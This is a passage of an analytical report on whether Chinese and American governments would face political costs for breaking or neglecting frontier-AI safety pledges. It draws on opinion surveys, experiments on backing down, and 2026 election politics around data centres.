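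Yet 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. An earlier Chinese survey, by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, shows a similar gap between support for rules in general and support for a halt. There, 90.8% supported compulsory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in social services, but only 27.4% wanted to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Another 5.7% wanted to pause all research on large models.

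A newer, broader survey found more concern. A university research centre surveyed 2,000 mainland adults online in July and September 2025 for Tsinghua CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). Respondents rated the threat that each of 17 security challenges posed to China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table shows five of these challenges.

| Challenge | Average score | Rated it a high or very high threat |
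|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the US | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | 44% |
| Use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general AI and super AI becoming a reality | 2.86 | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 25% |

Uncontrolled AI ranked 13th among the threats, but three in ten people considered it serious, slightly more than said so of nuclear war. The question was about danger to China, so it may have missed people who worry about humanity as a whole. Twice as many people worried about competition with the United States as about uncontrolled AI, so a government that neglected safety tests and said it was keeping up with the Americans would be appealing to a more common fear.

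In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany and China, every Chinese participant who rated the misuse of AI by criminals gave it the highest possible risk score. They saw much less risk in AI surpassing human intelligence. Survey answers are so rarely unanimous that very few people can have rated the item on criminals, so the result is only weak evidence that Chinese people, like Americans, worry more about what humans will do with AI than about AI acting alone.

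### How far to trust the answers

Chinese respondents may hide opinions they think could get them into trouble. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive their payment of 3 to 20 yuan. The researchers consider most of their questions apolitical, but acknowledge that those about regulation and about cooperation with the United States are political. Some students may have supported regulation because the government does.

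Fear of answering honestly probably does not explain why only 17.3% of the students were worried about extinction. In a YouGov poll on which Corvino and Li modelled their question, 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. If 44% of the students had been worried, about three in five of the worried ones must have hidden it, which seems unlikely on a question that doesn't mention the government. But the students were at two elite universities and answered more than two years ago, so they are a poor guide to what most Chinese people think now.

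Stanford HAI warns that online samples can also contain too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. In Tang and colleagues' survey, 48.7% of rural residents and 38.1% of urban residents thought AI would replace their job, or the job they wanted. About two thirds of the population is urban, so a purely urban sample would understate this belief by 3 or 4 points. Most of the difference between Ipsos's 85% and Tang and colleagues' 31.6% therefore probably comes from the wording of the questions.

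These surveys also measure concern, not salience, and none of them asked what people would do if the government neglected AI safety. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) quotes Yawei Liu of the Carter Center describing the Chinese public as one "we actually don't know much about". Liu was discussing a survey of 2,506 people on foreign policy, a subject pollsters have studied more than AI.

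### Who can punish a Chinese leader?

In a country without competitive elections, senior officials may be the audience that matters. Weeks argues that officials in a one-party state or a military junta can often act together against a leader, because they have their own positions and supporters. In a personalist dictatorship, the leader controls officials' careers and the security services, so anyone who starts plotting is likely to be caught.

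Weeks tested this with data on military disputes between states. Other countries resisted threats from one-party and military regimes about as rarely as threats from democracies, but resisted threats from personalist dictators more often. In one example of such punishment, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in 1964, and their complaints included his handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

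Chinese party elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, though both times over domestic politics. Xi Jinping is in a stronger position. He had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018, began a third term as party leader in 2022, and has since expelled several of the country's most senior generals. On Weeks's account, the closer China comes to personal rule, the less its leader has to fear from colleagues if he breaks a commitment.

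Ordinary people can also punish their government by protesting. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss studied Chinese protests against foreign countries, which the authorities sometimes allow and sometimes stop. The authorities let crowds gather outside American diplomatic buildings in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented protests in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet.

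Weiss argues that China's leaders signal their intentions to foreign governments by allowing or preventing protests. Protesters are hard to disperse and may turn on their own government if it seems weak. By allowing a protest, leaders make it more dangerous for themselves to back down, which gives the foreign government a reason to believe that they won't. By preventing one, they show that they want a settlement.

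The government could in theory make an AI pledge more credible in the same way, by letting people march for strict testing. But this would create an independent movement with opinions about how the state regulates powerful companies, which the party has a strong interest in preventing. The marches would also draw on different emotions, because the marchers would be asking their government to accept a limit that foreigners want, whereas nationalist protesters demand that it stand up to foreigners.

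### Experiments on backing down

Takei and colleagues cite three experiments as evidence of audience costs in China. In each, researchers asked Chinese citizens what they think of their government after it fails to act in an international dispute, usually over territory.

Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two of these tests for a 2019 study. One used an imaginary crisis, and the other reminded people of real events in China's territorial and maritime disputes. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But tough, vague threats raised approval, even though the government did nothing afterwards. Approval also rose when the government justified its restraint by promising that China would succeed in the future.

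In a 2018 article, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston looked for ways Chinese leaders could back down from a crisis over disputed islands without losing support. They found that some justifications reduced public disapproval, including an appeal to China's identity as a peaceful nation. In 2021, Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen also found that the public punished empty threats, which they attributed largely to concern about China's international reputation.

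Fear of criticising the government should not create a false difference between groups in such experiments, because the groups are randomly assigned and face the same risk. But it may hide part of a real difference if people who disapprove after an empty threat are reluctant to say so.

The results on vague threats show that China's leaders can gain approval from tough language and lose nothing when they don't act on it. The same may be true of promises to keep AI safe. MIRI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, quotes Xi in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as saying in July 2026 that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This pledge is so vague that a citizen would struggle to prove the government had broken it.

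The bigger difficulty is that the experiments concern territory and national honour. Chinese schools and news media have taught people for decades that foreigners seized Chinese land, so participants already cared about the subject. Few people have been taught at school to care whether a laboratory tests a model for dangerous capabilities. Li and Chen's finding leaves one possible exception, because people who care about China's reputation might object if they accepted that their government had broken a promise to other countries.

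### When anger has changed policy

The Chinese government has changed technology and safety policy several times after public anger. The table shows four cases and how long the main response took.

| What angered people | What the authorities did | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery apps that gave riders dangerously little time (magazine investigation, September 2020) | Told platforms not to judge riders by the strictest times their algorithms produced (July 2021) | 10 months |
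| A wildlife park that made visitors scan their faces (lawsuit, October 2019) | The Supreme People's Court ruled that residents could refuse face scans as the only way into their buildings (July 2021) | 21 months |
| A car crash that killed three students seconds after the driver took over from driver-assistance software (March 2025) | Told carmakers to test software properly before releasing it and not to exaggerate what it could do (April 2025) | 18 days |
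| A fire that killed ten people in Ürümqi, a city under long Covid restrictions (November 2022) | Ended most lockdowns and compulsory testing (December 2022) | 13 days |

The fire led to the most serious challenge to the government. Many people believed that Covid barriers had stopped residents from escaping, which officials denied. Crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to resign. The protests probably sped up the change in policy, but they were not the only reason for it. The government had already loosened some rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading beyond its control and the economy was weak.

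In the other three cases, the government could direct the anger at companies. Regulators disciplined the delivery platforms and carmakers and appeared to be protecting the public, though they had previously allowed the practices. The rules on facial recognition restricted businesses and building managers much more than the police. If a Chinese AI company caused an accident after officials had failed to test its system, the government would probably punish the company too, and might even gain approval by doing so.

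The crash is the closest of the four to frontier AI, since the authorities responded by demanding better testing before release. But they did so only after three people died, and anyone who owned a similar car could imagine being in the crash. People also experienced the riders' deadlines, the face scans and the lockdowns directly or saw their neighbours experience them, whereas an untested frontier model harms nobody until something goes wrong.

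Harm that people feel does not guarantee a government response either. The layoffs of the 1990s went on for years despite severe hardship. Censors have deleted posts about accidents involving self-driving vehicles, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the nineteenth-century English workers who smashed textile machines. In all four cases in the table the authorities gave way, and there is no comparable list of the complaints they ignored.

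The government probably has more to fear from the public over jobs than over any other AI issue. ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026) describes workers' fears as AI begins to reshape the job market. In Tang and colleagues' survey, 47% of people with no more than a primary education thought AI would replace their job, compared with 34.1% of graduates. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to "exercise prudence" about how quickly they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. According to Farquharson's *China's AI Jobs Problem* (2026), officials had not called so clearly for slower adoption before, although policy still strongly favours spreading AI.

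It isn't clear that public anger caused this. Officials may have worried about unemployment, or wanted to avoid protests before any began, which would be a case of leaders responding to latent opinion. But the guidelines protect workers from the spread of AI, and a government can follow them carefully while leaving its most powerful models untested.

### A broken pledge to foreigners

Suppose China promises the United States and others to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and then quietly stops. The Chinese and U.S. leaders did at least agree in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

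Most Chinese people would probably be indifferent to the breach. The state controls much of what they can read about foreign criticism, so many might never hear of the breach. Those who did would have to care enough about AI testing and a promise to foreigners to risk complaining.

Some would be pleased, especially if the complaint came from Washington. In Tsinghua CISS's 2025 survey, 78.8% of respondents thought the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise. *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports that Chinese feeling towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 out of 100 in the second half of 2025, and cites a poll in which 83% said the US was not friendly. Many people would believe the government if it said the Americans had broken the agreement first, or that the tests were a trick to slow China down.

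News coverage could strengthen this reaction. Tsinghua CISS showed some respondents news reports on trade between the two countries before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. The average rating was 48 among people who read positive reports, 35 among those who read negative ones and 41 among those who read nothing. Neutral reports produced the highest rating, 50, so ratings did not rise steadily as coverage became more positive. Still, a few articles produced a 13-point gap between the positive and negative groups, and a state campaign against an American accusation would last much longer.

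A minority might be angry if the government abandoned the pledge. In Corvino and Li's survey, 60.7% of students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Nearly 88% of respondents to Tsinghua CISS's survey wanted China to maintain or increase its participation in globalisation. People with these views have a reason to want the pledge kept, but both questions invited agreement with official policy. If the government blamed the Americans for its decision, some of this support would probably disappear.

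After an accident in China, people would be angry first about the deaths, and they would blame the government mainly for its policy rather than for breaking its pledge. The pledge might still add to the blame by giving people evidence that officials had known about the danger, which would make it harder for officials to claim ignorance.

### Officials and scientists

Experts are the Chinese audience most likely to notice a lapse. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, calls itself the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Some of the government's potential critics already speak publicly about AI risk. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that ran the 2025 survey, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that China and the United States share a responsibility not to contribute jointly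 to "systemic, or even existential, risk".

These people can warn leaders in private, and Xi's statement about loss of control suggests that such warnings reach him. But they are poorly placed to punish leaders for a lapse. A scientist who objects to one depends on the state for funding and permission to travel, and cannot ask an opposition party to take up the cause. It is also unclear whether the government wants the public to hear these concerns. SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) asks how willing the state is to share its "rather gloomy prognosis" on such dangers with ordinary people.

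Senior officials could in principle punish a leader, and they could learn of a breach more easily than the public. But if they had approved the decision to stop the tests, they would have no reason to object to it. Lower-ranking officials also seem unlikely to criticize it. Among officials and civil servants in Tang and colleagues' survey, 46.2% strongly agreed that people should use AI more, and 32.7% said they understood AI fairly well or very well, compared with 12.5% of all respondents. They were not asked about safety tests, and officials who are enthusiastic about AI may still want them, but officials have more to gain professionally from rapid deployment than from caution.

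A broken pledge might matter more if Xi's rivals were already looking for reasons to remove him, as Khrushchev's colleagues were. They could add it to a list of his errors, especially if it had led other countries to drop their own pledges or impose sanctions on Chinese technology. A foreign government could not count on this when deciding whether to trust China, because it cannot see what happens in the party's private meetings. Chinese scientists who meet their foreign counterparts might tell them whether the tests were still going on, but doing so without permission would put them at serious personal risk.

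## Could voters punish caution on AI instead of laxity?

Voters could punish a government for being too careful with AI, but American polls suggest they are more likely to punish carelessness. Most respondents say they would accept slower progress in exchange for safety, though their support weakens when pollsters mention that China might take the lead. A government's own supporters might also turn against caution if AI safety became a partisan issue.

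### What people might blame caution for

Suppose a government keeps its pledge and makes a company delay a new system for six months while inspectors test it. A foreign rival releases a similar system first, and opposition politicians can name the company that lost business. If the tests prevent a catastrophe, nobody will know. Healy and Malhotra found that voters gave presidents no credit for disaster preparation, so voters probably wouldn't reward the government much for the tests.

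Voters are less likely to blame caution for lost jobs, because most Americans expect AI itself to reduce the number of jobs. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about 8 in 10 adults want the government to make protecting workers a priority, so ministers could defend a delay on those grounds. President Trump argues the opposite, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes AI development as a centrepiece of his economic agenda, meant to bring investment and jobs. But losing to a rival is probably a more dangerous accusation than losing jobs, because voters can see which country has the best AI system but can't see the growth they would have had under looser rules.

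### Safety against speed

In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group concerned with technology and national competitiveness, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% chose the alternative, developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

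Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found a smaller majority in March 2025, when 62% preferred strict rules and 20% preferred having fewer rules in order to promote innovation and competitiveness.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The survey paired most of its policy questions with the strongest objection. Support for oversight ranged from 59% for national security tests of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Voters preferred required government reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%.

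They were less keen on stopping AI development altogether. They preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, although they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but 38% when the alternative included AI rules. A government that halted development when it could have required tests might therefore lose the support of some people who want strict rules.

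### When the rival keeps going

Most Americans want AI to be safe and want the US to stay ahead in it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety before innovation, and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people rank safety against staying ahead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10.

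Two polls in 2026 gave different results when people had to choose between caution on AI and staying ahead. In April, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz 2026). More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But in a September Politico poll, Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise the lead (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The Politico question probably made caution sound like a bigger sacrifice because it mentioned slowing down, whereas people can imagine strict rules that cause hardly any delay.

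A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, isolates the effect of mentioning China better, because the same people answered the same question twice. At first, 19% preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% did, while 50% still wanted limits.

The table estimates how such changes would affect an election. It starts from the earlier figure of 6% of voters willing to vote on AI, who could lower a lax government's lead by at most 2 points if they all wanted strict rules. It then divides that 6% in the same proportions as the respondents who took a side in each poll.

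| Poll | What the question mentioned | Chose caution | Chose speed | Largest fall in a lax government's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% | 1.6 points |
| Fox News, December 2025, reported by Balara | Staying ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | 1.2 points |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation, less competitiveness | 62% | 20% | 1.0 point |
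| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | China becoming the world leader | 50% | 33% | 0.4 points |

Caution wins in every row, but the penalty for laxity in the last row is only about a quarter of that in the first. The Fox News result shows that mentioning China does not always change the answer. That question gave China as a reason to hurry but did not tell people that America would lose its lead by being careful.

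In a real dispute, opponents of a pledge would bring up China constantly, especially if China had made no similar pledge or had broken one. The 2024 poll included no reply to that argument, but in a real dispute supporters would answer it, and they could argue that safety rules help America compete. When the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked in January 2025 how the United States should keep its lead over China, 45% preferred export controls and security requirements, while 25% preferred subsidies and less regulation. But the first option was about holding China back, so the result is weak evidence on whether people would accept limits on American companies.

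Fear of losing the lead in AI may also influence voters less than politicians think. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that only 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced than China, while 36% thought China was ahead. In the same survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI, and 34% called it somewhat important.

An international pledge may be harder to defend than a domestic rule. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, while 71% supported mandatory safety tests before release and 13% opposed them. Among Republicans, 49% supported coordination.

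### Companies or the government

Voters who want strict rules may still blame someone other than the government for a lapse. In Quinnipiac University Poll's AI survey, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. If a company skipped a safety test, many people would be angry with the company first.

Trump's agreement with the industry makes this more likely. On 29 September 2026, executives accepted voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. A company that later refused an assessment would break its own promise, so much of the inconsistency cost would fall on the company.

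But people can blame both. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought that neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher, distrusts the companies and blames the government for leaving them alone, complaining that "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want".

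But a voter angry with both the president and Congress may not know whom to vote against. Democrats have won both houses, so from January each party can accuse the other of blocking a law.

### Which party would gain

A party "owns" an issue when voters reliably trust it to handle that issue better than its rivals. These four polls from 2026 suggest that neither American party owns AI.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or no answer |
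|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July, reported by Daniller and colleagues | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, late September, reported by Labow | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, late September | 42% | 29% | 29% |

Much of the variation between these polls comes from the answers they offered. Pew and AP-NORC let people choose "neither", and 51% did in Pew's poll and 39% in AP-NORC's. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, so more of its respondents picked a party.

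The Republicans' 2-point edge on AI in the New York Times/Siena poll was within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes that AI was the only issue on which they led. Republicans were 15 points ahead among voters aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

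Quinnipiac found a 13-point Democratic lead on AI, but the same voters preferred a Democratic House by 51% to 39%, so many of them probably named the party they already supported. A voter who wants to punish lax conduct needs a party she expects to be stricter, but Rothschild points out that both parties have changed their positions often and that Democrats lack a common plan.

### How people take cues from parties

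Few voters have time to study an AI treaty, so many will judge it by the views of politicians and experts they trust, which political scientists call elite cues. In John Zaller's model, which Adam Berinsky extended to opinion about wars, well-informed people tend to support a policy when leaders of both parties agree on it. When the leaders disagree, people follow their own side. In Berinsky's experiment on a hypothetical military intervention in South Korea, party cues affected support, but information about casualties had no statistically significant effect.

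Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine experiments on subjects including climate change, the rise of China and the use of force. They gave people the same expert opinion, attributed to a Republican expert, a Democratic expert or one with no stated party. Where the parties were not already divided and many people did not yet share the experts' view, all three versions moved opinion, even when the expert came from the other party. On polarised subjects, people resisted experts with no stated party, and only partisan endorsements moved opinion.

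If AI safety is still unpolarised, an independent scientist who reveals a skipped test could persuade voters in both parties. If it becomes polarised, most Republicans would wait to hear what Republican politicians think. But Guisinger and Saunders chose subjects on which experts broadly agree, whereas AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Even now, a minister could probably find a qualified expert to defend the government.

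### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Americans are beginning to divide by party over the AI industry and the race with China. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it highly important that America lead in AI. In a Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Party is not the only influence, since slightly more independents (64%) than Democrats viewed AI unfavourably.

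Republicans and Democrats still largely agree on safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 72% of each group supported mandatory testing before release, and 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The widest gap, 11 points, was over export controls, which more Republicans supported. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that only 13% of Trump's voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

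Other pollsters have found the same agreement where elections are close. *Common Ground 2026*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, tested proposals that included regulating large AI programs. In nearly all the competitive states and districts it surveyed, two thirds of each party supported every proposal. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) found that 81% of voters in ten toss-up House districts preferred guardrails to no regulation. If these voters mean what they say, a politician in a close race risks more by opposing safety rules than by supporting them.

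This agreement may not survive a fight over a particular law or treaty, because a president can give his supporters a reason to oppose it. Trump's statement attacking the September calls for a slowdown did not split the parties, which still agreed about human control in Labow's poll later that month. A long campaign might split them.

### Supporters who excuse and opponents who have already left

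Republicans seem more likely to want AI safety rules than to criticise Trump for resisting them. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 73% of Republicans prioritised safety over innovation, but only 28% thought Trump did. At least 45% therefore put safety first without believing that he did. Only 18% disapproved of his handling of AI, while 40% approved and 42% were unsure. So at least 27% of Republicans put safety first and did not believe Trump did, but still did not disapprove of his handling of AI.

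Some of them may not have been following the subject. In the 2016 experiment, Republicans did punish Trump for an empty threat, but that was before he took office.

Democrats disapproved of Trump's AI policy by 86% to 4%, but this lost him little support, since 81% of Democratic voters in Pew's July survey already thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against him. The figures in *Trump and AI* imply that Republicans made up about 30% of its sample, so Republicans who disapproved of his AI policy were only 5% or 6% of likely voters. He may have lost many of them anyway, since 23% of Republicans disapproved of his presidency as a whole.

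The voters Trump could most easily lose or win back are less committed. Daniller and colleagues found that 12% of registered voters disapproved of him, but not strongly. Of this group, 31% favored Republican candidates, 31% favored Democratic candidates, and 28% were unsure.

Partisan sorting could make caution lose a government as many votes as laxity, even if most of the public still favoured strict rules. Suppose 100 voters are willing to vote on AI, of whom 75 want strict rules and 25 want speed, and half of the 100 support the government. If party has no influence on their views, about 37 of the government's 50 supporters want strict rules and 13 want speed, so it risks more votes by being lax. If all 25 voters who want speed are among its 50 supporters, those supporters are evenly split, and it risks as many votes by being cautious as by being lax.

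A president from the other party, whose supporters all wanted strict rules, would not risk losing their support by being cautious. An American pledge on frontier AI would then be more credible under one party than the other, and foreign governments would have reason to doubt that it would outlast a change of president.

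## Can a government pay a price while most voters are not watching?

A government can suffer politically for lax AI conduct even when most voters are not following the issue. Organised groups, legislators and state governments can make it harder to govern, and a leader may hold back because an opponent could make voters care later. In the United States in 2026, these pressures seem to have been much more effective on data centres than on frontier AI.

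### Latent opinion

Audience costs seem to require public attention because people cannot punish a lapse they never think about. The main objection is that politicians plan ahead. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), the political scientist V. O. Key argued that politicians worry most about latent opinion. Hardly anyone may care today how a government tests AI systems, but a minister still has to consider how people would react if a newspaper explained it a week before an election.

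R. Douglas Arnold applied a similar idea to legislators in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). He argued that members of Congress consider voters who don't follow an issue as well as those who do, and ask how likely a challenger, a journalist or an interest group is to rouse the inattentive ones. Voters can then hold a member responsible if they notice an effect, connect it to a government decision and see what the member did to bring it about. Politicians who expect blame try to obscure these links, for instance by leaving the decision to an agency or avoiding a recorded vote.

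Voters are unlikely to notice a skipped AI safety test, but the other steps toward blaming the government are easier when a president has signed a public agreement. Basu (2026) argues in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that, after their agreement of 29 September, neither Trump nor the AI companies can plausibly deny responsibility if things go wrong. An opponent could remind voters that Trump had accepted the companies' promises instead of rules.

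The threat of future attention can restrain a leader even if that attention would take away few votes on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a pledge adds 1 point to a president's lead through faster growth, but carries a 10% chance that an opponent turns the breach into a scandal that cuts her lead by 5 points. On average, the breach gains her half a point. But a president who is 3 points ahead would win if she kept the pledge, and breaking it gives her a 10% chance of losing. A president who is half a point behind would lose if she kept the pledge, and breaking it gives her a 90% chance of winning. The threat therefore restrains leaders with a modest lead the most, and has little effect on those who expect to lose.

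Leaders also have to guess what people would think if they paid attention, and current polls may mislead them. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran the same survey experiments on the American public and on a group of military officers and strategists. The public was more willing to support using nuclear weapons, but members of the public who knew a lot about the weapons or considered the issue important answered more like the officers and strategists. People who start following AI might likewise move towards expert opinion. However, AI experts disagree with each other, and people who already follow a subject may differ from those who start following it after a scandal.

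Clear cases of latent opinion restraining anyone are hard to find. The senators who voted for gun rights as their elections approached were responding to people who were already campaigning, and so was Reagan when he softened his language on nuclear war.

### Two governors change their minds

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, signed a law in 2015 that exempted large data centres from sales tax for 20 years. In November 2025 he was still calling Texas the "epicenter of AI development". He began to reverse course in June 2026, five months before an election. He told regulators to make data centres pay for the electrical infrastructure they need, and then called for ending the tax break and prohibiting AI data centres in rural neighbourhoods. In August he paused new connections to the grid while its operator audited every project. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit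 approval for data centers*, reports that on 21 September he also ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audits were complete.

Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted he would lift the pause on 4 November, the day after the election. He lost, and his office lifted it on 13 November. The official reason was that the grid operator had finished gathering information on the projects' effects on nearby communities. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the operator had received responses about 433 of 465 projects, but did not plan to publish its full findings until 10 December. One of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power plant to serve a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

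The halt on permits lasted 53 days. Its timing is consistent with Governor Abbott fearing voters until the election but not afterwards. The official reason may be partly true, since Abbott had always described the pause as temporary, but the agency could have waited another month for the findings.

Texas is a poor test of latent opinion, though, because people were already angry. Hinojosa was campaigning on the issue and burned a copy of the tax break law in a video.

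Pennsylvania comes closer. Josh Shapiro, its Democratic governor, launched a fast-track permit programme in November 2024 and said the following June that his administration was "all in on AI". About 20 months after the launch, he removed data centres from the programme and signed an order to slow their development. Inside Climate News' *Will Josh Shapiro's Data Center Past Haunt his Political Future?* (2026) reports that his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, attacked him over his early enthusiasm, but that this had no visible effect on the polls. In July, 56% of Pennsylvania voters approved of Shapiro and 34% disapproved. On his handling of data centres, 24% approved, 34% disapproved and 42% were unsure.

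Shapiro therefore changed course when he was in little danger of losing and two fifths of voters had no opinion of his record on the issue. At the signing, he said feedback from communities "has really shaped my perspective on this matter", according to Spotlight PA's *Data center politics take over PA midterms* (2026). He may also have been thinking about voters elsewhere, since he is considering a run for president in 2028 and a rival could bring up his record.

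There is little other evidence of the governors' motives. At the webinar Mills reported on, Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates on communications, interpreted both governors' shifts as signs of growing public resistance, but acknowledged that he had not seen the governors' internal polling.

Huangpu (2026), in *Where Shapiro and Garrity stand on Pennsylvania data centers*, reports that both candidates became less enthusiastic about data centers as public frustration grew, and Garrity came to support a pause. When candidates converge like this, public opinion can influence policy without affecting the election result, and few voters will tell a pollster that the issue decided their vote.

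Some politicians changed only what they said. Rosemary Brown, a Republican state senator whose challenger was campaigning mainly against data centres, announced in February that she would introduce bills to regulate them, but she had not done so by 20 August.

### What congressional staff expected

In a Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staff in April 2026, only 7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues in the midterms. The figure for energy was 14%, and some of those answers may reflect worries about data centres' electricity use.

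The staff were about right, since 1% of people polled by Cygnal after the election said AI had driven their vote. But by August, candidates in at least 20 competitive races for the Pennsylvania legislature had taken positions on data centres. Politicians evidently responded to an issue that few voters would put first.

The survey covered what voters would care about but not what an opponent could make them care about, so a staff member who left AI out of the top three might still have advised a senator not to vote against safety tests. Even so, the answers suggest that in the spring few members of Congress were hearing from their own staff that neglecting AI would lose them votes.

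### Groups, donors, legislatures and states

Interest groups can make a government act on a lapse that hardly any voters have noticed. In October 2026 two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found that the Texas environmental agency's automated filing system was still approving some data centre construction permits despite Abbott's order. The agency suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made developers apply on paper.

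Few Texans were probably reading construction permits. Abbott's order gave the groups a public standard to check the permits against, and a pledge to test frontier AI would give safety campaigners one too. But in November, Public Citizen accused the agency's leaders of issuing permits without sharing the audit results and called on its commissioners to resign, and the agency kept issuing permits. It may have listened in October mainly because the governor was about to face voters. If so, the groups' influence depended on voters, even though most voters were not paying attention to the groups.

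Donors and investors can also punish a government quietly, but many of them, like those behind Leading the Future, would punish it for being cautious. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX wants to build the data centre in Texas, spent about $224 million on the state's politics this election cycle, mostly to support the Republican candidate for Senate. Share prices slipped on 14 September after AI company leaders called for slower development, and a president who cares about the stock market could take that as a warning against strict rules.

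A legislature can do more to an executive than an interest group can. It can withhold money, as Congress did with the MX missile. It can also refuse to confirm appointments, write a broken pledge into law or make officials testify before its committees. A committee chair who suspects that the government has stopped testing AI systems can ask about it without broad public support, and the answers may then reach people who had never thought about the subject.

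Companies seem to take this possibility seriously. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported a month before the midterms that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House. The same may happen in the states. *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* (Rizzo, 2026) reports that Democrats who won Republican seats in Pennsylvania's legislature say they will prioritise data centre regulation in 2027.

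Voters who were thinking about the cost of living elected many of these legislators, but the legislators can still use their positions to investigate or restrict AI. An executive can therefore face political consequences for lax AI policy because voters were angry about something else. This makes those consequences less dependent on how much voters think about AI. However, a president can veto a bill, and the legislators may choose to focus on living costs instead.

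State governments can take control of policy away from a president. New York has its own law on frontier AI. In July its governor issued the first statewide moratorium on very large new data centres, and lawmakers in more than a dozen other states considered limits. A state could require AI companies that do business there to run the tests that a president had promised other countries and then abandoned. But it could not make the president keep the promise, and foreign governments would have to trust a law that the next state legislature could repeal.

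### Trump's changing position

Trump changed his tone on AI several times in the autumn of 2026.

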